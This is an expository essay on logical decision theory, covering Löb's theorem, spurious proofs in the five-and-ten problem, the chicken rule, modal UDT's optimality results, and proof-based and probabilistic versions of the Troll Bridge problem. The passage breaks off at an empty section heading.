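Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let X be a contradiction, written ⊥. Then □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA does not prove a contradiction, so Löb's theorem implies that if PA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) describes a version of Gödel's theorems computer-checked in the proof language Lean.

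Löb's theorem can also yield a proof of a statement that seems to depend on itself. In Levine's example, two copies of a program play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other cooperates. Let X be "both copies cooperate". If X has a proof, both copies find the proof they need and cooperate, so X is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves X, and both copies cooperate.

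These programs can search for ever, which no real program can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources. It replaces □X with "X has a proof of at most k symbols", and the two copies still cooperate if k is large enough. According to Levine, nobody has yet worked out how large k must be. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the theory of such programs in Lean, in about 159,000 lines of code, most of which AI agents wrote. It also describes a difficulty that does not show up when searches are unlimited. A program may need to prove that another program's search failed, and proving that no proof of at most k symbols exists may itself take more than k symbols.

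### The five-and-ten problem

Let A be the agent's action and U the amount of money it gets. The world program pays 5 if A = 5 and 10 if A = 10. Demski and Garrabrant's agent spends some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

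This looks safe, because taking $5 really yields 5 and taking $10 would really yield 10. But the arrow is the "if" of formal logic, and X → Y is false only when X is true and Y is false. If X is false, X → Y is true whatever Y may be. Consider the sentence P:

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5, because 5 is more than 0. It gets 5, so "A = 5 → U = 5" is true. It doesn't take the $10, so "A = 10 → U = 0" is also true. So if P is provable, P is true. All of this follows from the code of the two programs, so PA can prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, and the agent takes the $5.

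The argument contains no mistake, and P is true. PA also proves A = 10 → U = 10, which is compatible with P because the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call a proof like that of P a spurious proof. Such a proof is valid, but its conclusion that an action has a bad result holds only because the agent doesn't take the action. The agent can't correct itself by thinking for longer, since it hasn't concluded anything false.

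People sometimes have equally strange thoughts about things they won't do. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. This is harmless because it only puts her off the worse option. The agent's absurd belief is about the better option, and it keeps the agent from trying that option and finding out otherwise.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making $10 the default and $5 the action that a proof can trigger. They also consider an agent that looks for any proof of what each action leads to, then takes the better action. Its choice depends on the order in which it finds proofs. If it checks short proofs first, it will take the $10, because the world program is simple enough that the ordinary proofs are very short.

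But a shorter proof can still be spurious. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes a world program that does a long calculation before paying out the $10. The ordinary proof about the $10 then has to include that calculation, but the spurious proof can leave it out because it only has to show that the agent never takes the $10.

Slepnev also gives an example in which the agent receives a proof from a separate program, checks that it is valid, and acts on it. That program looks for a proof that the $5 action yields 5 and that anything else yields at most 5. If it finds one, the agent takes the $5, which makes the statement true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Checking each step therefore doesn't protect the agent, because its choice also depends on which valid proofs it receives.

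Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces it to the need to compare actions. Suppose an agent takes an action as soon as it can prove that the action yields at least 7. It relies on a single statement, "if I take this action, I get at least 7". Acting makes the "if" part true, so the agent gets at least 7 as long as its axioms are sound. An agent that wants the highest utility also needs statements about actions it won't take, and these can be true merely because the "if" part is false.

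Giving the agent a less ambitious goal doesn't necessarily help. Fallenstein considers an agent that departs from a fallback action only if it can prove that another action is better. If the fallback is taking the $10, the agent can still prove that the fallback yields 1 and take the $5, which makes the proof's conclusion true.

### The chicken rule

To prove something spurious about the $10, the agent has to be able to prove that it won't take the $10. Vladimir Nesov suggested a rule that prevents this, and Slepnev published an agent that uses it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that tells it whether a given sentence is provable, so its search has no time limit. It works as follows:

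1. If PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, take action a.
2. Otherwise, find for every action a a utility u such that PA proves A = a → U = u.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

The first step is the chicken rule, named after Slepnev's phrase "play chicken with the universe". Suppose PA could prove A = 10 → U = 0. It also proves A = 10 → U = 10 from the world's code. Since U can't be both 0 and 10, PA would then prove A ≠ 10. But the chicken rule would then make the agent take the $10, so PA would have proved something false. This can't happen if PA is sound. The same argument rules out a proof that taking the $5 yields the wrong amount, so the agent finds the right values and takes the $10.

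The agent never uses the first step, but having it in the code is enough to block the argument from Löb's theorem. Without this step, a spurious proof of P would lead the agent to make P true, whereas with it the agent would respond to such a proof by taking the $10, which makes P false.

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and because it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule is an odd thing to build into a decision procedure, since nobody would advise a person to do whatever she is surest she won't do. But Benson-Tilsen also proves that something equivalent to the rule is unavoidable for one simple kind of agent.

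For each action, this agent goes through a list of possible utilities in order and stores the first one it can prove the action would yield. If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, then PA also proves that the action would yield every utility on the list, so the agent stores the first one.

Suppose the list for the $10 starts with 0 and the list for the $5 starts with 5. If PA proved A ≠ 10, the agent would store 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and take the $5. So if A ≠ 10 is provable, it is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves A ≠ 10, and the agent again takes the $5. Benson-Tilsen shows that the only orderings that guarantee the best result, whatever the actions really yield, are those in which every list starts with the highest possible utility or a made-up value above it. With such an ordering, a proof that the agent won't take an action makes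 that action look as attractive as possible.

### Modal UDT

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, checks each available action for a proof in PA that "if I take this action, I get this outcome". The agent takes the first action for which it finds such a proof, or a default action if it finds none.

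The agent uses a form of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses a policy, a plan for what to do after each possible observation, instead of choosing an action once it has made an observation. The agent in the five-and-ten problem observes nothing before it acts, so its policies are its actions. Modal UDT is the version of this agent written in provability logic, which has the provability operator □ and the ordinary connectives but leaves out the details of arithmetic.

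In the five-and-ten problem, modal UDT first looks for a proof that some action yields 10. PA proves that taking the $10 yields 10, so such a proof exists. If PA is sound, the agent can't act on a proof that taking the $5 yields 10, because it would then get only 5 and PA would have proved something false. So the agent takes the $10.

*From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) gives a short version of this argument in provability logic. Let p be "the agent takes the $10". The agent gets $10 exactly when p is true, and p is true exactly when PA proves that p implies getting $10. So p is equivalent to □(p → p). Since p → p is trivially provable, p is true. A mechanical procedure can evaluate formulas like this, so a computer can in principle work out what modal UDT does in any problem that provability logic can express.

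Modal UDT has no explicit chicken rule. Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, introduced and defined modal UDT in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2017). In the discussion below the post, he says he can't remember why the rule was ever needed. Demski replies that the agent contains a sort of chicken rule anyway, because if PA proved that the agent won't take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, and the agent would want to take it.

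Some spurious proofs remain. Fallenstein points out in the same discussion that if the agent considers the $10 before the $5, it may be able to prove that it will take the $10. PA then also proves, spuriously, that taking the $5 yields 10, but the agent still takes the $10. More generally, when the agent acts on a proof, it makes the "if" part true. If PA is sound, the agent then gets the outcome in the proof, and it has already checked that it couldn't prove a better one.

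### When modal UDT gets the best outcome

This argument shows that modal UDT gets the best outcome it can prove. Whether that is the best outcome available depends on the decision problem and on the agent's axioms.

The problem must be extensional, which means that any two programs that take the same action get the same outcome, however different their code. People working on these agents also call such problems "fair". Newcomb's problem is extensional if the predictor is always correct, since every program that takes one box then gets $1,000,000. A problem that pays $10 only to programs written in a particular language is not extensional.

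*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* describes two versions of the theorem. Both apply to problems that have finitely many actions and outcomes, can be expressed in provability logic, and can be proved extensional in PA. In the original version, for every such problem there is a true sentence φ such that if modal UDT searches for proofs from PA together with φ, it gets the best outcome any agent could get.

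An extensional problem assigns one outcome to each action, and the proof takes φ to be the list of these assignments. With φ as an axiom, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best outcome, so its search stops there at the latest. The search can't stop earlier, at a better outcome, because the agent's axioms are true and no action leads to a better outcome.

Adding the answers as an axiom may seem like cheating, so the improved version compares modal UDT with an arbitrary rival decision theory. If modal UDT's axioms are true and strong enough to prove the rival's action and the outcome it gets, modal UDT does at least as well. It can reason that the same action would bring it the same outcome, so it either copies the rival or finds a better option first.

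The improved version also doesn't need a special axiom for each problem. For every problem of the right kind, some axiom in a series of consistency axioms is strong enough. The weakest is that PA is consistent (¬□⊥), the next is that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency (¬□□⊥), and each later axiom adds another box. The result also holds for an agent with an explicit chicken rule.

No single choice of axioms works for every extensional problem. Given any agent, someone could design a problem that calculates what this agent would do in it. Any agent that takes the same action gets the second-best outcome, and any agent that takes a different action gets the best one. The problem is extensional because two programs that take the same action get the same outcome, but the targeted agent always gets the second-best one. If the target is modal UDT with weak axioms, a version with stronger axioms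 can prove what the target does and choose differently, but someone could design another problem aimed at the stronger version.

The theorem also holds the problem fixed when comparing agents, but other players may choose their moves based on what they expect the agent to do. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game from Slepnev in which a person and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person has heard that UDT is a very good predictor, so she writes 9 and trusts it to adapt. The agent proves that she has written 9, so it writes 1. This is the best reply to 9, so the result is consistent with the theorem, but the agent gets $1 and the person gets $9 even though the agent is the better predictor.

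The theorem doesn't cover the troll's bridge, because the troll reacts to faults in the agent's logic as well as to whether the agent crosses.

### The resemblance to EDT

PA proves A = a → U = u exactly when PA, with A = a as an extra axiom, proves U = u. So the agent evaluates an action by adding "I take this action" to what it knows and seeing what follows. EDT does the same with probabilities. Suppose an EDT agent gives probability one to everything PA proves and positive probability to each of its actions. If PA proves A = a → U = u, then P(U = u|A = a) is 1 and V(a) is u, which is the value the proof-based agent uses.

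The two agents therefore also agree in Newcomb's problem if the predictor works by running the agent's code. Slepnev used this example for his chicken rule agent. The world program puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent's code outputs "one box". PA can prove from the world program alone that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so the agent takes one box. The proof-based agent doesn't need to be told that the predictor is running a copy of it because, as Demski notes about modal UDT, such an agent treats any program provably equivalent to its own as a copy of itself.

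The resemblance is limited because Susan's lesion is only statistically correlated with smoking, so "Susan smokes" doesn't logically imply that she has it. A proof-based agent would have no such implication to prove, and it couldn't use her probabilities without becoming more like EDT.

Both agents have trouble with actions they know they won't take. An EDT agent can't score such an action because its probability is zero, while a proof-based agent can prove that it has every possible score. The EDT agent in *Troll Bridge* has its own chicken rule for this reason. Benson-Tilsen warns that the rule may not carry over easily to probabilities, since in one way of assigning probabilities to logical statements it might only force the action's probability to be infinitesimal.

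Even when an action has positive probability, its score may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it almost always goes left. It could go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. P(outcome|right) is well defined, but it describes what happens to a damaged agent. If that is why the agent always goes left, its reasoning is faulty. They also discuss exploration, the probabilistic counterpart of the chicken rule, where the agent occasionally takes an action regardless of its score.

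Soares and Fallenstein show that the proof-based method can fail when it is applied to anyone else's choice. Suppose a program can output High, Med or Low, with utilities of 3, 2 and 1, but its code always outputs Low. PA proves that the program won't output Med, so PA also proves that if it outputs Med, the utility is 3. Someone who uses modal UDT's procedure to find the program's best option may therefore pick Med. No harmful proof of this kind can exist when modal UDT reasons about itself, because it would act on the proof and so refute it, whereas a program that always outputs Low would never act on the proof.

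## Why does a proof-based agent refuse to cross the troll's bridge?

The bridge puzzle grew out of an attempt to tell spurious proofs from informative ones. For the program that always outputs Low, PA proves both "if it outputs Med, the utility is 2" and "if it outputs Med, the utility is 3", but only the first matches what we mean by the result of outputting Med. At a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, Scott Garrabrant suggested that proof length could separate the two. He conjectured that if PA has a much shorter proof of φ → ψ than of φ → not ψ, then ψ would be true if φ were true.

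The idea has some plausibility. A spurious proof works by showing that φ is false, after which PA can prove φ → not ψ just as quickly as φ → ψ. So if one of the two has a much shorter proof, that proof must rely on something else, presumably a real connection between φ and ψ. For example, a proof that Med yields 2 needs only the list of utilities, while a proof that Med yields 3 has to establish that the program outputs Low, which could take very long for a complicated program.

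Garrabrant deliberately left "much shorter" and "what would happen" undefined. He offered the conjecture as a sufficient condition, not a definition of counterfactuals. Most people at the workshop expected it to be false. After many failed attempts to find a counterexample, they began calling it the Trolljecture.

### Fallenstein's odd counterfactuals

Fallenstein had already described a problem that turned out to be a counterexample. Action 2 leads to a middling outcome. Action 1 leads to the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it leads to the worst. If PA is sound, it never proves that an agent won't do something the agent does. So any program that takes action 1 gets the best outcome, including a program whose only instruction is "take action 1", but modal UDT takes action 2 and gets the middling outcome.

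The trouble comes from the chicken rule, which modal UDT contains implicitly. To evaluate action 1, the agent considers what holds in all the models of PA (situations that its axioms allow) where it takes action 1. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so in some models there is a "proof" that the agent won't take action 1. In those models the chicken rule makes the agent take it, and the worst outcome follows. The agent actually takes action 2, and it takes action 1 only in models like these. PA therefore proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome.

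In Fallenstein's problem, the agent has no sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, which is normally a sign that the agent understands the consequences of its choice. By contrast, if a problem rewards action 1 when PA is consistent and action 2 when it isn't, modal UDT can't prove anything useful about either action. It falls back on its default, and nobody would expect it to do well. An agent with stronger axioms than PA can escape Fallenstein's problem, but someone could write a similar one for the stronger axioms.

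### Eisenstat's counterexample

Eisenstat found a simpler case, which *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes in full. Action 2 yields a utility of 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves A = 1 → U = 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

Almost every mathematician would say that action 1 pays 10. But PA proves that it pays 0. Slightly shortened, the argument inside PA is:

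1. Suppose A = 1. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so □(A = 1 → U = 10).
2. PA can check that a search has succeeded, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1. That is, □(A = 1).
3. It follows that □(U = 10).
4. Action 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent.
5. So U = 0.

If PA is consistent, it does not prove A = 1 → U = 10. If it did, the agent would take action 1, and PA would prove both U = 10 and U = 0. So PA proves A = 1 → U = 0 but not A = 1 → U = 10. The conjecture then implies that if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and PA would be inconsistent.

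Eisenstat grants that people may not have firm intuitions about this. Someone might reasonably give some probability to both 10 and 0. It would still be surprising if the right notion of a counterfactual assigned probability 1 to the less plausible answer.

The conjecture compares the lengths of two proofs, so one could object that it doesn't apply here, where one of them doesn't exist. Eisenstat's reply is to let the agent search only proofs of at most n symbols. PA can then also prove A = 1 → U = 10, by a proof that traces the agent's computation and shows that it takes action 2. Any such proof must be longer than n symbols, since otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1. But the length of the proof of A = 1 → U = 0 grows only in proportion to log n, or roughly the number of digits in n. So the proof of the wrong counterfactual can be made shorter than the other by as large a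 margin as anyone likes.

### The bridge

The payoffs at the bridge are Eisenstat's payoffs doubled, minus 10, so 10, 5 and 0 become 10, 0 and −10. Abram Demski wrote *Troll Bridge* in 2019 because the problem had been circulating without a good introduction. He thinks the troll story came from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, but he isn't sure.

In this version, the "dumb reason" for crossing that the troll punishes is unsound logic. The utilities are:

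- U = −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent
- U = 10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent
- U = 0 if the agent stays off the bridge and wades through the stream.

The agent looks for the best utility it can prove:

1. If PA proves A = cross → U = 10, cross.
2. Otherwise, if PA proves A = stay → U = 10, stay.
3. Otherwise, if PA proves A = cross → U = 0, cross.
4. Otherwise, if PA proves A = stay → U = 0, stay.
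5. Otherwise, stay.

This agent is modal UDT with the outcomes of 10 and 0 written out. Modal UDT takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, so Löb's theorem doesn't easily lead it to a bad choice.

### The proof

Let B be the sentence "A = cross → U = −10". The aim is to show that if B is provable, it is true. Inside PA, the argument goes:

1. Suppose □B, and suppose also that the agent crosses.
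2. The agent crosses only at line 1 or line 3 of its code. So PA proves either A = cross → U = 10 or A = cross → U = 0.
3. PA also proves B. Since U can't have two values, PA proves A ≠ cross.
4. A false "if" part makes the whole conditional true, so PA proves A = cross → U = 10. The search in line 1 of the code therefore succeeds.
5. PA can check that this search succeeds, and it knows the agent's code, so it proves A = cross.
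6. PA has now proved both A ≠ cross and A = cross, so it is inconsistent.
7. The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U = −10.

This shows that □B → B. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

Demski's own version skips a step. It goes from step 2 to the conclusion that PA is inconsistent, on the grounds that U would have to equal both −10 and 10, or both −10 and 0. But both statements about U are conditional on the agent crossing, so together they imply only that the agent doesn't cross, which PA can prove without contradicting itself. A contradiction also requires PA to prove that the agent crosses. Readers of the post supplied that part in the comments, and steps 4 and 5 derive it from the implicit chicken rule.

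A commenter named Stuart noticed a second gap in the original presentation. Demski applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, but in general PA can't go from X → (□Y → Y) to X → Y. If it could, we could let Y be a contradiction and X be the statement that PA is consistent. The first formula would then be trivially true, and the second would mean that PA is inconsistent. The version above avoids the problem by including the crossing in B, so it applies Löb's theorem with no assumptions left.

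If PA is consistent, it has no proof that crossing yields 10 or 0, because either proof, combined with B, would produce the same contradiction. It also has no proof that staying yields 10. PA proves that staying yields 0, so such a proof would imply that the agent doesn't stay, but the agent would respond to it by staying. The search therefore reaches line 4 of the code and finds the easy proof that staying yields 0, so the agent takes the stream.

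### A sensible decision with an odd belief behind it

Demski doesn't object to the agent's decision not to cross. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency, so we should expect an agent that needs proof of safety to refuse. This agent would have refused even if PA had proved nothing about crossing.

Demski finds the agent's belief strange. The agent has a proof that crossing means being blown up, though the bridge is in fact sound and PA is, as far as anyone knows, consistent. It also treats crossing as something that would make PA inconsistent, although the consistency of arithmetic doesn't depend on what the agent does. Some of Demski's readers think this reasoning is perfectly sane for such an agent.

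As in the five-and-ten problem, the agent hasn't proved anything false, since B is true when the agent doesn't cross. But unlike the spurious proofs that the chicken rule was meant to stop, the proof of B doesn't start from a proof that the agent will stay. PA can't prove that the agent will stay, because the chicken rule would then make it cross. PA rules out neither action, but it proves that the agent crosses only if PA is inconsistent.

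Conversely, if PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that crossing yields 10, so the agent would cross at line 1. PA therefore proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. The inconsistency plays the same role as Susan's lesion, because it would make both the agent cross and the bridge explode. Demski has come to think of the bridge as "the real smoking lesion" because he is generally dissatisfied with how the original case is set up. In the bridge case, the correlation follows from the agent's own code and doesn't have to be stipulated.

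Giving the agent the extra axiom "PA is consistent" helps only if the troll still checks PA alone. The agent could then prove that crossing yields 10, and it would cross safely. But the troll is supposed to punish inconsistency in the agent's own logic, so it would have to check the stronger system, whose consistency the agent again can't prove.

### From the act back to its cause

Eisenstat attributes the problem to the step from "the agent takes action 1" to "its proof search succeeded". The search is a cause of the action, so this step infers a cause from its effect. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* calls such reasoning "causally backwards". It is logically valid, but it isn't what we mean when we ask what would happen if the agent acted differently.

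In Pearl's causal graphs, an intervention cuts the arrows that lead into the action. The corresponding cut at the bridge would be between the agent's proof search and its crossing. Supposing that the agent crosses would then imply nothing about what PA proves, and the argument would stop at step 2. Eisenstat points out that nobody had a good equivalent of this cut for logical statements.

It is also unclear how many inferences from an action to the computation behind it should be blocked. Blocking all of them would also stop the proof-based agent from taking one box when Newcomb's predictor runs its code, and many supporters of proof-based agents favor them because they take one box. The diagnosis identifies the suspicious step in the proof but doesn't provide a rule that forbids only the bad cases.

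### Does the result depend on how the agent is written?

Stuart also objected that the argument seems to depend on the "else" clause in the last line of the agent's code. If that clause were "cross" instead of "stay", the agent might cross without having proved anything, and step 2 would fail. He was suspicious of an argument that depended so much on this detail.

Demski replied first that it would be worrying enough if an agent's good sense depended on its default action, since nobody knows how to choose the right default in advance for every problem. Demski's second reply was that if the agent crosses by default, the troll can be changed to blow up the bridge whenever the agent reaches its default. The agent would then no longer seem to think it controls PA, but it would still reject an action because taking it would be a sign of its own insanity, and its reasoning would still be circular.

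For the agent above, a simpler answer is that its last line never runs. PA can always prove that staying yields 0, so the search stops by line 4 and the contents of line 5 don't matter. Stuart accepted a similar point about a more general agent that goes down a long list of possible utilities. The objection does apply to Eisenstat's shorter agent, which looks for only one proof. If its default were action 1, it would always take action 1.

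The order of the searches matters more than the default. Suppose we swap lines 1 and 2, so the agent first looks for a proof that staying yields 10. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove this, and the agent would stay. So if the agent crosses, its first search failed, which means there is something PA doesn't prove, and PA is therefore consistent. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that crossing yields 10, and the agent crosses and gets 10.

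Demski sketched an argument in the comments that the original proof works with the lines in either order, but the sketch treats "PA proves that PA proves X" as "PA proves X". The order matters at step 5. With the lines swapped, PA can no longer show that the agent crosses just by checking that one search succeeded, because it would also have to show that an earlier search failed.

This agent escapes only because the troll checks for the wrong fault. Suppose the troll instead uses Fallenstein's condition, and blows up the bridge if the agent crosses although PA proves that it won't. An agent that crosses in that situation does so because of the chicken rule, which also counts as a dumb reason. Steps 1 to 3 of the proof already show that PA proves A ≠ cross, which is all this troll needs to blow up the bridge if the agent crosses. The agent then refuses to cross whichever search it runs first.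 So the version with inconsistent arithmetic does depend on details of the code, as Stuart said, but a troll can be designed to fit those details, as Demski said.

### What became of proof length

Eisenstat's example refuted Garrabrant's conjecture, but *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes a new way to base counterfactuals on proof length, which came out of a conversation with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later MIRI workshop. The new version adds our beliefs about arithmetic to the premises, even when this makes the premises contradict the action we are supposing.

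In Eisenstat's example, the premises would be that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. These can't both be true, so they imply every statement, including U = 10 and U = 0. But U = 10 has a shorter proof, which only requires looking up the utility of action 1 when PA is consistent. Proving U = 0 requires using Gödel's second theorem to show that the agent doesn't take action 1, then deriving U = 0 from the contradiction. The proposal gives each statement a value between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if its shortest proof is much shorter than the shortest proof of its negation. U = 10 then gets a value near 1 and U = 0 a value near 0, as they should.

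These values are only informative if the contradiction in the premises is hard to find. A mathematician can say a lot about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because its proof is so long. If the premises contradict each other after a few lines, every statement has a short proof, so no value can be very close to 0 or 1. People seem able to reason usefully even from premises like these. Before Russell discovered his paradox, mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently about sets from axioms that lead to a contradiction in a few steps.

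The new conjecture also applied only to someone judging an agent from outside, and didn't cover how an agent should use such values to make its own decisions. Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too, and the post now opens with a notice that the conjecture fails.

Appel's *Counterfactual Induction* takes a different approach. It tries to build proof length into a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time through a market of traders. An ordinary logical inductor learns to recognize kinds of statements that are always false, and gives new statements of those kinds a tiny probability long before anyone could disprove them. Traders can then distort the probabilities conditional on such a statement while spending very little, so there is little reason to trust those probabilities. Appel also thinks conditional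 probability poorly describes how people think about what-ifs. Someone who wonders how a shortage of Estonian lumber would affect the price of pencils just imagines the shortage, without estimating the probability of both events and dividing by the probability of the shortage.

Let A now stand for a set of assumptions, which may be contradictory. Appel's first idea for the value of a statement φ in the "world" where A holds was

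V(φ) = (length of the shortest proof of ⊥ from A and φ) / (length of the shortest proof of ⊥ from A).

If the shortest proof of a contradiction from A takes a million symbols and adding φ reduces this to a thousand, V(φ) is 0.001, so φ fits badly into that world. If φ has nothing to do with the contradiction, V(φ) is 1. But V(not φ) may then also be 1, even though the two should add up to 1.

Appel therefore used a modified form of this ratio as an upper limit on V, and added four requirements. The values of φ and not φ must add up to 1. Statements that are equivalent by elementary logic, given A, must have the same value. A must have value 1. The value of "φ or ψ" can't exceed the sum of the values of φ and ψ.

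The results resemble probabilities but needn't be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events will happen, and every statement that names one, two or three of them has value ½. This satisfies the requirements about sums. The four statements that name three events have a total value of 2, but under any probability distribution their probabilities add up to 3, because each event appears in three of them. If a market set its prices by a probability distribution, someone could sell one share in each of these four statements for a total of 3, pay out 2, and keep 1 for certain. So the market has to use a looser kind of price.

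Appel could show that some values meet every requirement except the last whenever A isn't contradictory by elementary logic alone. But Appel had trouble proving that the last requirement was compatible with the others. Even with that proof, counterfactual induction would mainly address the complaint that proof-length counterfactuals were vague. Measuring length more precisely doesn't by itself address Eisenstat's complaint, which was that a short proof can lead from an action back to its cause. According to Demski, proof-length counterfactuals are essentially a generalization of the chicken rule, and the bridge was invented as a problem for them.

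## Does an agent that weighs probabilities also refuse?

The proof-based agent's refusal to cross the bridge is understandable, because it acts only on what it can prove, and PA can't prove its own consistency. An EDT agent can take risks, so if it thinks its logic is probably sound, crossing ought to be a good bet.

Let e be the probability that the bridge would blow up if the agent crossed. Staying is worth 0, and crossing is worth

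10(1 − e) − 10e = 10 − 20e,

so the agent should cross whenever e is below one half. If the explosion cost only 0.000001, crossing would be worth 10(1 − e) − 0.000001e, and the agent should cross unless e exceeded about 0.9999999.

Research on a related problem also gives some reason for optimism. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time. Earlier work on this question required agents to prove that their actions would meet some standard, which made Löb's theorem a serious obstacle. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. At the bridge, though, Löb's theorem causes problems for these agents too.

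### The agent and its troll

The agent in the probabilistic version of *Troll Bridge* respects logic, which means that it gives probability one to whatever PA proves and zero to whatever PA refutes. Suppose that it also gives some positive probability to everything PA doesn't refute. No real program could have such beliefs, because no algorithm can tell of every statement whether PA proves it, but the idealization keeps the argument short. The agent decides as follows:

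1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(stay) = 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and stay if there is a tie.

Lines 1 and 2 deal with actions of probability zero, which have no conditional expected utility. Pruss (2026) suggests in *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory* that decision theory may apply only to agents that give every option a nonzero probability. Lines 1 and 2 are one way to build such an agent.

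The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of line 1. That is a dumb reason to cross, since line 1 makes the agent cross when it is certain that it won't. If the agent crosses because of line 3, it gets 10.

Like the original chicken rule, line 1 never applies if PA is sound, so the troll is no danger to an agent with sound logic.

### The proof

As before, let B be the sentence "A = cross → U = −10". PA can reason about the agent's code, including the fact that its beliefs respect logic. Inside PA:

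1. Suppose □B, and suppose also that the agent crosses.
2. It crosses because of either line 1 or line 3.
3. Line 3 applies only if P(cross) is positive. Since PA proves B, the agent gives probability zero to crossing and getting anything other than −10. So V(cross) = −10.
4. PA also proves that staying yields 0, so V(stay) = 0. Line 3 would therefore make the agent stay.
5. So the agent crosses because of line 1, the troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.

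This shows that □B → B, so by Löb's theorem PA proves B. The agent is therefore certain of B, so its expected utility conditional on crossing is −10, and it stays.

The proof is shorter than the one for the proof-based agent because it only has to show that a good reason for crossing is unavailable, rather than derive a contradiction in PA.

Conditioning enters at step 3, and made-up numbers can illustrate its effect. Before taking the proof into account, the agent might give probability 0.001 to crossing because of line 1 and 0.5 to crossing because of line 3. The probability of an explosion given crossing is then 0.001/0.501, or about 0.002, and crossing is worth about 9.96. The proof rules out crossing because of line 3, so the agent must move that 0.5 to staying. The only crossings left are the ones that the troll punishes, so the probability of an explosion given crossing becomes 0.001/0.001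 = 1.

The result would be the same if the agent had started with a probability of one in a billion for line 1, because the number cancels. The agent can still believe that its logic is almost certainly sound, but it can't use this belief to support crossing, because it takes crossing as proof that something has gone wrong. In the simple calculation at the start, e is 1.

Demski treats this as a worse failure than the proof-based agent's, because here the decision seems wrong as well as the belief.

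### Smaller losses and different ties

The proof uses the number −10 only to show that crossing scores lower than staying. If the explosion were worth −0.000001 instead, the same steps would show that crossing yields that amount, and the agent would still stay. It would turn down a likely gain of 10 to avoid a tiny loss.

The argument works even if the loss is zero, meaning that being blown up is exactly as good as wading through the stream. If PA proves that crossing yields 0, the two actions tie and line 3 makes the agent stay. The agent could then cross only because of line 1, and it would get 0. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields 0, so the agent stays and gives up the 10. The argument fails only if being blown up is better than the stream.

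In this last case the agent's rule for ties matters. For an agent that crosses when there is a tie, *Troll Bridge* uses a troll that also blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of a tie. The troll then punishes every crossing that the proof has to consider, so the argument works as before. With a loss of 10 or of 0.000001, the troll doesn't need this change, because once PA proves B, crossing scores strictly less than staying and no tie can arise.

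What does make the size of the loss matter again is doubt about whether there is a troll. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a little uncertainty often won't help, since an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can have the usual trouble within that 95%. The same can happen at the bridge. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the troll exists, and that crossing is no evidence either way. If it is convinced that an existing troll would strike, crossing is worth

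0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × 10 = −9,

and the Löbian argument applies to the case in which the troll exists. But if the explosion costs 0.000001, crossing is worth about 0.5 even on the assumption that any troll would strike. The agent then crosses because of line 3, and a troll would leave it alone. With 5% doubt, the agent is safe from the argument as long as the loss is below about 0.53.

### Agents that don't know every theorem

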